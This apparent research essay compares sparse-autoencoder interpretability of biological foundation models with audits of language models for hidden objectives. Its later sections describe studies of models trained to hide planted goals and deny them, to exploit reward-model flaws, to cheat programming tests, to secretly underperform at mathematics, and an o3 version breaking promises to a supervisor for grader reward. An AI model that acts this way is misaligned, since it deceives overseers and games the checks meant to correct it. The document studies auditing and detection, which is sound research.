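Attention is only one part of the network, and SAE features might capture regulation better. For *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of both models, which produced 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. He labeled each feature by testing whether the 20 genes on which it was strongest overlapped with any gene list in five databases more than expected by chance. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of Geneformer's features matched at least one list, compared with 29% to 34% of scGPT's.

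He then removed 50 well-labelled features from layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time. For the median feature, predictions for genes covered by its label changed 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. For the most specific feature, which he had labelled as inhibiting cell differentiation, the ratio was 114.5. These results, which no database could have supplied, show that Geneformer uses many of these features, roughly as their labels suggest.

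The same experiment on scGPT found no effect, with a median ratio of 0.98. But Kendiukhov had not saved the genes' original activity levels and had to give scGPT the same value for every gene, so the result is weak evidence about scGPT.

Kendiukhov tested whether the features also encode gene regulation. He gave Geneformer data from cells in which biologists had silenced one of 100 genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors, and looked for features that were stronger or weaker than in untreated cells. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes. But the changed features corresponded to genes the transcription factor is known to control for only 3 of the 48 factors, or 6%, which fell short of his 30% criterion for success.

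Even a perfect model would have missed some of the 48. TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real relationships, and on average only 2.5 features responded to each silenced gene, which left few chances for a match. Kendiukhov also tried an SAE trained on cells from several tissues, and it succeeded for 5 of the 48. None of the original three was among those five, so both results may be largely luck.

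He concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not the SAE. That may well be right, since training a model to predict which genes are active together does little to teach it which one controls the other. But he tried only one SAE design, and another design or a non-SAE method might find regulation that his missed.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a companion study, shows that a finding can be true of a model but predict biology poorly. The study removed features and recorded which features in later layers changed as a result. Where both features had labels, 53% of these links joined biologically related features. The links are real in the model, because removing one feature changed the other. But they predicted the direction of change in gene-silencing experiments only 56.4% of the time, when chance would be about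 50%.

### Features that match nothing

Roughly half of Geneformer's features match no database, and researchers often leave such features out. Earlier circuit tracing followed only 30 features per layer, chosen from those with the most labels. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined what this choice excluded by removing each of 4,065 features in layer 5 in turn and counting how many features in later layers changed substantially. The most connected feature affected 2,138 others, and the median feature affected 284.

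Of the 20 most connected features, 8 matched nothing in the databases, so a study that selected features by their labels would have missed them. Kendiukhov presents this 40% as a striking sign of bias, but it is no higher than the rate across the whole layer, where 46% of features had no label. The better conclusion is that researchers can infer almost nothing about how much a feature matters to the model from whether it has a label.

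An unlabelled feature may represent biology that nobody has described yet, or it may be an artefact of the SAE or the training data. It may also represent something familiar that the labelling method failed to recognise, perhaps because 20 genes were too few to reveal it. These possibilities call for different responses, but the absence of a match doesn't show which one applies.

Kendiukhov looked for indirect evidence in the atlases. Between 95% and 98.5% of the unlabelled features tended to be active together with labelled ones, in groups with a recognisable biological theme. But 6 to 12 groups per layer contained nearly all of the features, so an unlabelled feature was almost bound to share a group with labelled ones. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and concludes only that most of the unlabelled features are not random noise.

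The exhaustive study also found a reason to distrust removal tests that show no effect. When Kendiukhov removed two features from the same pathway together, the effect was about 74% of the sum of their separate effects. With three features, it was 59%. The features partly duplicate one another, so removing only one can understate its importance.

### Untrained networks and repeated runs

One control that needs no database is to run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. When Simon and Zou did this with shuffled ESM-2 weights, every match with a Swiss-Prot concept disappeared. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training SAEs on models with random weights. In many settings, however, the automatic labels for the resulting features scored about as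 well as labels for features from trained models.

A likely reason is that even a random network passes along which word it received. An SAE can then find a feature that fires on a single word, which a labelling program can easily describe and the automatic score gives full credit. Simon and Zou instead looked for concepts such as binding sites, which a random network cannot represent. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely comparing against random networks, and also measuring how abstract the features are.

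A related control changes the SAE and leaves the model as it is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which key parts kept random values throughout training. One family of these versions explained 94% as much variance as the fully trained SAEs. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

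Biological labels again seem harder to match by accident. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, trained a general-purpose chat model to predict the folded shapes of proteins, then used an SAE to look for features in it. Of the SAE's features, 13.7% matched Swiss-Prot labels, against 1.1% for an untrained dictionary of features. Even at 1.1%, though, a list of 10,000 features would contain more than a hundred spurious matches.

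Researchers can also retrain the SAE from a different random starting point to see whether the same features return, and often they don't. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that 21% of features recurred across three runs on a small model of patients' medical histories, compared with an earlier figure of 30% for language models. The paper advises against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

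The share of SAE features that are stable across random seeds depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the SAE could use 64 at a time, 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256. A feature reported from a single run may not appear again with a different seed.

A feature that doesn't recur from run to run may still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the unstable features together cover a region of the activations that recurs across runs, but each SAE divides that region differently. The stable features carried most of the information that mattered for the model's predictions, while each unstable feature had little effect. Repeated runs therefore give at least a hint about what the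 model uses, and they require no knowledge of biology.

The features in an SAE also depend on its size. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for a set of SAEs trained on protein models, explains that a small SAE might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. All of these features would match real biology, so a match doesn't show whether the model itself represents these sites as one concept or three.

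### Labels written by a language model

So far, biology has had the advantage that its labels come from databases curated by people, but that advantage is shrinking. In 2026, Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a protein model called ESMC with an SAE of 16,384 features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that several instances of GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a description of every feature. Simon and Zou had already used a language model to describe some of their own features in 2024.

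Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* explains that the labelling system maps each feature onto known biology from protein databases, so the descriptions are not pure guesswork. But most of InterPLM's features had no label from Swiss-Prot, while every ESMC feature has a description. Either ESMC's features are far easier to interpret, or the language model wrote plausible descriptions of features that a stricter test would have left blank. A user who reads only the descriptions cannot tell which is true, and no longer gets the useful warning that a feature matches nothing.

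Hu and colleagues used the features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes. A simple classifier correctly classified 78.9% of the test proteins using only which features were active, and 85.6% when it also used how strongly each was active. A classifier based on three-letter fragments of the sequence scored 57.3%, and BLASTp, the standard program for finding similar known proteins, scored 80.5%.

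These results show that the features contain a lot of information about enzymes, but don't test the descriptions. The classifier didn't use the descriptions, so shuffling all 16,384 of them would not have changed its accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also identified the features that best distinguished each broad type of enzyme, and the features' descriptions fit those types. The best feature for enzymes that break bonds using water was one that GPT-5 had described as the geometry of a well-known catalytic site. A wrong description would probably not have fit so well. But the labelling system had drawn on databases that record what many proteins do, so this agreement is partly circular. A better test would be to hide some well-studied proteins from the labelling system and check whether its descriptions correctly predict where the features fire on them.

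This procedure is close to the one that produced the auditor's "deception" label, but biologists can check their labels by experiment. If GPT-5 describes a feature as a zinc-binding site, a laboratory can test whether the protein binds zinc there.

### Why the failures count in biology's favour

A defender of biological models can answer that researchers found these failures because they had independent biological data. Without the data from silencing genes, attention's agreement with TRRUST would have looked like success, and nobody would have discovered that a gene's variance predicts more. Kendiukhov offers his tests as reusable quality control for other studies of single-cell models, and several would suit other fields. Wherever researchers can measure an outcome, it is good practice to compare a method with the simplest available alternative and check whether it adds anything to that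 alternative.

This is a strong argument for using biological models as a test bed. In Simon and Zou's control with shuffled weights, database concepts distinguished a trained network from a random one, but automatic label scores often did not.

However, Kendiukhov notes that he had no decisive positive control, meaning a realistic case in which his methods should find regulation and do. He ran the methods on simulated cells whose gene regulation he had specified himself, and they recovered much of it. But he built the simulation on his own theoretical assumptions, so the result shows mainly that the methods are consistent with those assumptions. When the methods find no regulation in Geneformer, the model may contain none, or the methods may be unable to detect it. More experiments on cells cannot settle which explanation is right. Researchers would need a model that they already know has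 learned which genes control which others.

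## What can an auditor check a suspected hidden goal against?

Auditors also lack a positive control, which would be a language model that researchers already know has a hidden objective, ideally one that arose in ordinary training. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AISI study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe the lack of highly capable misaligned models to test on as a central challenge in evaluating lie detectors.

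### Why there is no record of a model's goals

Swiss-Prot can exist because many laboratories can study the same enzyme and compare their results, whereas a hidden objective is specific to one model. The developer's records of the training data and rewards don't reveal which goal the model learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a medical classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of recognising pneumonia. Its answers looked correct on data like its training data. Similarly, a language model whose only goal is a high score from its automatic grader can appear to have the goal its developers intended.

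A hidden objective may change a model's behavior only in rare situations. If it affects one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing any effect.

Asking the model about its goals is little help. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasons that it should side with users over graders because graders will reward that choice. Its answer looks honest but comes from the motive the auditor is looking for. Even an honest model may not know what its goals are. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has a misaligned goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it.

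Researchers also disagree about what it means to have a goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, hold that a system has a belief or desire to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. Some philosophers also require an internal structure that represents what the system believes. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can use this pattern to predict the program's play, yet each move may come from a general search through possible positions, with nothing in the program that represents a discovered attack. If a language model had a goal only in this predictive sense, a white-box tool such as an SAE would have no feature to find.

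In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat goals as representations and ask whether different representations capture the same behaviour. When they do, an auditor cannot tell from behaviour alone which one a model has. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that language models can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts, and that in those contexts they have goals in the same sense that a robot's planning software does. On that view, a model may have no goal that holds across all contexts, so an auditor has to ask in which contexts it has one.

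Smith and colleagues point out that beliefs are easier to infer in animals than in language models. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can then infer its beliefs from its behavior. An auditor knows neither the model's goals nor its beliefs. A false answer could come from a goal of misleading combined with accurate beliefs, or from a goal of helping combined with mistaken ones.

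### How much a clean audit is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models like the one under audit have a hidden objective, and that the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. With prior p, false-alarm rate f and sensitivity s, the chance that a model has a fault after a clean audit is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective and 900 do not. An audit clears 855 of the 900. If its sensitivity is 60%, it also clears 40 of the 100 that have a hidden objective. A model that passes therefore has a 40/895 chance, or about 4.5%, of having one.

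| Sensitivity | Faulty models that pass | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 10.0% |

If the audit's sensitivity is 20%, a clean report barely lowers the estimate from 10%. If it is 5%, the estimate doesn't change, because the audit is as likely to flag a sound model as a faulty one. The auditor sees the same clean report in every row. The false-alarm rate matters much less here. Raising it to 20% would only increase the 4.5% estimate to 5.3%.

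To find out which row applies, researchers must run the audit on more than a handful of models with confirmed faults. If an audit caught the fault in 6 of 10 models, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 26% to 88%, and the chance of a fault after a clean audit could be anywhere from 1.4% to 7.9%. Researchers must also confirm the faults by some means other than the audit, because otherwise the sample would leave out the faults that the audit tends to miss.

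No such sample of natural hidden objectives exists, so nobody can measure how sensitive an audit is to them. Researchers instead measure how sensitive it is to faults they have planted.

### Planting a fault

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary replies, while others appear only in particular settings. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

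The team made half of the models by training Llama to imitate a version of Claude's side of example conversations. Claude acted out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, and the team added 3,000 ordinary ones so that the model would behave normally on most inputs.

For the other half, the team used documents that describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. They generated 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. After training on these texts, Llama showed the behaviour when the team told it that it was PRISM-4.

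Many of the new models confessed when asked directly, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides its goal. The team therefore built an automated interrogator that tried to extract confessions, sometimes by writing the first words of the model's reply. Another language model rewrote the resulting confessions to remove anything revealing. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learned to imitate the rewritten replies. Models trained with KTO also received the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and their denials were firmer. The team combined 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession, which produced 56 models.

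The team then gave each model 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed the behaviour more than Llama did without the added training. The ground truth is limited to what the researchers trained each model on and how it behaves. They don't know whether it has a goal or a collection of habits, and they can't rule out other faults that Llama already had. If an auditor reports one of those faults, the scoring counts a true finding as a miss.

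Another model organism comes closer to having a goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, copied an earlier model that exploits flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They first trained Llama on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploit these biases, but left five biases out of this stage. The model came to exploit those five more often as well, though it had only read about them. Habits copied from examples would not explain this, while a general aim of pleasing reward models would. (So would a tendency to do whatever the documents describe.)

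Training this model not to confess changed how it explained its behavior. Before that training, when a questioner asked why it had ended an answer about photosynthesis by recommending documentaries, it replied that reward models tend to prefer such endings. Afterwards, it told the same questioner that the documentaries were valuable suggestions for anyone interested in learning more.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

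A sensitivity measured on model organisms is useful only if natural faults are about as hard to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason to doubt that they are. They studied 33 organisms, some their own and some from other researchers, each trained on a single narrow topic. They ran each organism and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few words. The texts had nothing to do with the planted topic, so the difference should have revealed little about it.

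The difference that training made to a model's activations often revealed the topic of what the model had learned. One language model had learned to love cats from training on sequences of numbers. When researchers translated the difference in its activations into words, "cat" and "kitty" were among the top results. When they added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the output included a "cozy cat coffee".

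An automated auditor with access to these differences and five prompts identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. Without the differences, the best auditor identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example concerns the same topic, so the model learns to keep that topic active all the time. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. A goal that arose in such broad training might also leave no trace, and a tool that relies on the trace would then miss it.

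Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. This made it unlikely that differences in how easily a tool found a quirk reflected how strongly the model showed it.

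They were large all the same. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led to the right quirk in 41.1% of attempts. The researchers also worked the quirks into a normal stage of the model's development instead of adding them at the end, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. For these models, the rate was 10.8%. It was 16.3% for "students", which are fresh models that had learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. (SAEs gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results.)

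If an audit's sensitivity dropped from 41.1% to 10.8% in the same way, the chance of a fault after a clean audit in the example above would rise from 6.4% to 9.4%. An auditor who had tested only on the easier organisms would not know this. The exact figures will not apply to other audits, because the experiment used small models of about a billion parameters and a preference for Italian food is very different from a hidden objective. But researchers could not predict from one quirk which training method would be hardest to detect for the next, so any single training method is a poor basis for estimating sensitivity.

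Model organisms can also be unrealistic in ways that make faults harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared two of the cake-baking models that showed their quirk equally often. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other had deteriorated and kept repeating itself. A tool that translates activations into words produced more quirk-related words for the healthier model. Across 19 of these organisms, the tool's performance had a correlation of 0.76 with how much general knowledge the model had kept.

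Wang and colleagues want developers to check that a model organism shows the planted behaviour, has kept its abilities, and still reasons and writes naturally. When they planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions, they found no consistent relationship between how much of its abilities a model had kept and how much it revealed about the bias. Models that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about a racial bias, while models that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less about a gender bias.

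The proposed remedies conflict as well. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training data, and even a small amount reduced the traces considerably. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts and compared eight pairs of models. With mixing, the activation oracle did substantially worse in two pairs, better in two and about the same in four. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is a specific need, because it made the model's written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Their medical models had almost no readable traces, so mixing had little to remove. The right mix seems to depend on the fault and on how researchers plant it.

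Tools that compare a model with its earlier version probably perform better on common model organisms than they would on natural faults. Nobody can say how much better, because that would require natural faults to compare with.

### Does the model believe it is lying?

Many audits look for deception, but a model organism labeled deceptive may not be lying. A model that says the sky is green is lying only if it believes otherwise. Training may have changed its belief or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex.

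Smith and colleagues illustrate this with animals. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out, only because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Safety researchers worry most about models that deceive like the poker player, but a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. One way to tell the difference is to change what the other party appears to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

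Instructing a model to lie is easier than training it to lie, but raises a similar problem. In one test that Smith and colleagues examined, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture. The test counts this as dishonest, though the model may be writing fiction for a reader who knows it is fiction. A probe trained on such examples might learn to detect role-play instead of lying.

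Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One earlier model organism was meant to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. In new situations where gender mattered, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

They then trained 13 organisms of their own and looked for the hidden belief in each model's written reasoning. They also gave some of the models tasks that required the belief without mentioning it. In one, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, and the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The newer of two base models acted on its planted belief about gender in 78% of such tasks, and the older one in 60%. Models that secretly underperformed at mathematics reasoned about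 doing so on 94% of new problems. These results are good evidence of a belief that goes beyond the training examples.

However, Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the check is partly circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can confirm only lies that they can already detect in some way. Here they confirmed lies by reading the model's reasoning, which favoured a detector that also read it. That detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The detectors that did not read the reasoning scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that researchers had asked for in a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these organisms. It is unknown how any of these detectors would perform on a model that lies without writing down its reasons.

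An auditor who only needs to catch harmful behaviour doesn't need this check, because a model organism that visibly misbehaves is enough. Supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" requires much more evidence.

### Testing explanations by changing the input

Researchers can avoid planting anything by testing an explanation's predictions. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from language models answering mostly real users' prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a short program that returns a random number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the program returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the upper limit as 9. A possible explanation was that the names of the inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. If so, renaming them should remove the error. Gemma made the error in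 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues automated this procedure. A language model reads 30 responses to each prompt and flags anything surprising. An investigating model then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. The team used these experiments to build a set of claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by no more than 15. These labels are ground truth about the model that doesn't depend on anyone's theory of why it behaves as it does.

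The researchers used the claims to test three white-box tools: activation oracles, SAEs and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true, with or without one of the tools. None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tested, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar with a second target model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

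The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this explains why the same kinds of tools have done better on model organisms. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that isn't in the prompt, so it stands out. In natural cases, the cause is in the prompt, along with many things that have no effect.

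The team also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Their predictions became much more accurate, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes equally well. The models therefore showed no sign of special access to the causes of their own behaviour, which is another reason for an auditor not to rely on their self-reports.

The negative result for the tools has limits. The predictor could read activations but could not change them, for example by ablation, because intervening would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. The test also included only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of responses, so it would have excluded a goal that appears in one of every 10,000 conversations.

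Experiments like these can show whether a particular change to the input alters a particular behaviour, and by how much, but not which internal computation is responsible. They are also of little use when nobody can change the relevant feature of the input without changing others. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so, but any edit that makes the prompt look less like a test probably changes other things too.

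A goal is harder to test than the effect of a variable name, because it should influence behaviour across many situations. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to test for one by changing what a model believes instead of what its prompt says. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Both should follow the leadership's preference if the model's goal is to do what its developers want, or the grader's if its goal is reward.

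The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Nobody had planted a goal in these versions. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is strong evidence that the model's behaviour on this task had come to depend on what it believed the grader wanted.

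The method works only if the auditor already suspects a specific goal, since someone has to write documents that would make a model with that goal behave differently. It also cannot show why the model follows the grader. A model might want approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval so that its developers will not retrain it and remove some other goal. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure treats both as reward-seeking. The second kind of model would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect its other goal, but an auditor could observe this only by convincing the model that they no longer could.

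## How much have interpretability tools helped in audits?

Auditors usually don't know in advance which goal to test for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a blind game that recreated this situation at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Four teams who knew nothing about a model's training tried to work out what was wrong with it. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly exploits supposed flaws in reward models, and the Llama model described earlier is a copy of it.

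| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters, training data, SAEs | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters, training data, SAEs | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters, training data, no SAEs | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | No | More than 70 |

Each successful team found the answer in the training data. The model had learned about the supposed flaws from invented documents, such as a food blogger's post about an Oxford study in which reward models favoured recipes with chocolate. Anthropic had mixed these documents into the data it gave the teams, at a rate of one in 10,000, and reading one nearly gave a team the answer.

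Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the SAE features that were most active on the final full stop. After going through almost 200 features, the researcher found one about biases in reward models. This feature was most active on the invented documents in the training data. Team 2 first collected odd behaviours by chatting with the model, then listed them in a prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was also about reward models.

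Team 3 relied on prefilling, writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. In hundreds of continuations, the team noticed repeated mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for a recurring fictional name turned up one of the documents.

The 90-minute solution is weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks, because the organisers separated the fastest person from the group after that person had finished. Anthropic had planned only one team with SAEs. When one member solved the game before most of the others were awake, the organisers made that person Team 1 and everyone else Team 2. Team 2 had the same tools and needed three times as many researcher-hours as Team 3, which had no SAEs.

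Marks and colleagues also found a way to reach the same documents with less compute. They ran a semantic search, which uses a small separate model to find texts with a similar meaning, on Team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search does not use the model under audit, so it cannot show what that model has learned. Team 1 may have been using the SAE as an indirect way to search the training data.

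SAEs succeeded in some cases where the search failed. When the model put chocolate into an unsuitable recipe, a feature about reward-model biases was active, although the recipe didn't mention them. Two such features were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the model's turn in a conversation. This suggests that the model's behaviour was connected to what it had learned from text about reward models. But the researchers made these comparisons after they knew the answer, and a blind auditor might not have thought to check these features.

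The SAEs also had the advantage of being trained on data that included the invented documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a follow-up study in which automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. An auditor from outside the company would rarely have the model's training data.

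Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, had neither the data nor the parameters. They noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but they could not rule out that Anthropic had trained each odd habit directly. Their failure shows the value of access in general more than that of interpretability, since Team 3 had the parameters but never used them.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

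Also in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether behavioural tests can verify safety claims, cites a similar 2025 result from *AxBench*, in which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations.

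These results count mainly against using SAEs to detect a problem that researchers can already describe. Harmful requests are easy to collect and label, so researchers can train a probe on them. They can't label examples of a goal they haven't thought of, so a tool that lists features without labelled examples could still help them discover one. The Anthropic game suggested that SAEs might help in this way, but didn't show whether a text search would do as well.

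Some researchers have since turned to tools that describe activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the company has learned a great deal from SAEs but calls their outputs complex. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that an activation oracle could extract a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word without stating it. Later audit tests compared several of these tools with SAEs and with plain conversation.

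### AuditBench

The largest comparison uses the 56 models of AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end of each run, it submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. They tested each tool in 16 runs per model, or 896 runs in total.

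| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering in a chat. In scaffolding, a second language model writes many varied prompts for the technique and returns all the results at once. The three best tools are all black-box, and each was useless when the investigator had to write the prompts itself.

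White-box tools raised the investigator's success rate on some models and lowered it on others. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. On these, the investigator succeeded in 40.2% of runs with chat alone and in 46.9% on average with one of the five white-box tools. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the same weaker training, the rate was about 34% with or without white-box tools. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and by 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

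Even on the easiest models, interpretability tools helped much less than scaffolded text completion, which succeeded in 86.6% of runs. On the hardest models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and the best tool improved on plain chat by only 2.1 percentage points.

The SAEs in this test came from Goodfire, the company behind the Evo 2 and Alzheimer's analyses. They provided little benefit across whole groups of models, but clearly helped with one document-trained model, which expresses scepticism whenever a conversation turns to specific laws on AI. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the scaffolded black-box tools.

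Goodfire had released these SAEs for the ordinary Llama 3.3 in January 2025, so their training cannot have included the planted behaviours. They may therefore have had a feature for AI regulation in general but none for the particular bias. The SAE that failed in the follow-up to Anthropic's game had the same limitation.

### Why useful evidence did not help the investigator

Before the full test, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful hints about the planted behaviour, using a subset of the models. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the investigator's success rate.

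One reason is that the investigator used its tools badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs where it could use plain text completion, it never did. When it could prefill the model's reply, it often used words the model would probably have chosen anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Misleading output also took investigators away from more useful work. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads, which lowered its success rate on the easiest models by 11 points. Similarly, investigators that read summaries of Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours.

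Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it. It is much easier to recognise that a feature fits a hypothesis than to think of the hypothesis. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was faking its solutions.

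A more capable investigator might make better use of the same output. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time of the test, and much stronger ones are now available. But a stronger investigator might also make better use of black-box tools, so it is unclear whether white-box tools would catch up. One commenter on the announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues argued that the results are mostly evidence against these particular methods, and weaker evidence against finding very different white-box methods that work. The commenter added that the results are still some evidence against further attempts, given how much effort has already gone into methods of this kind.

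### Separating the tool from the conversation

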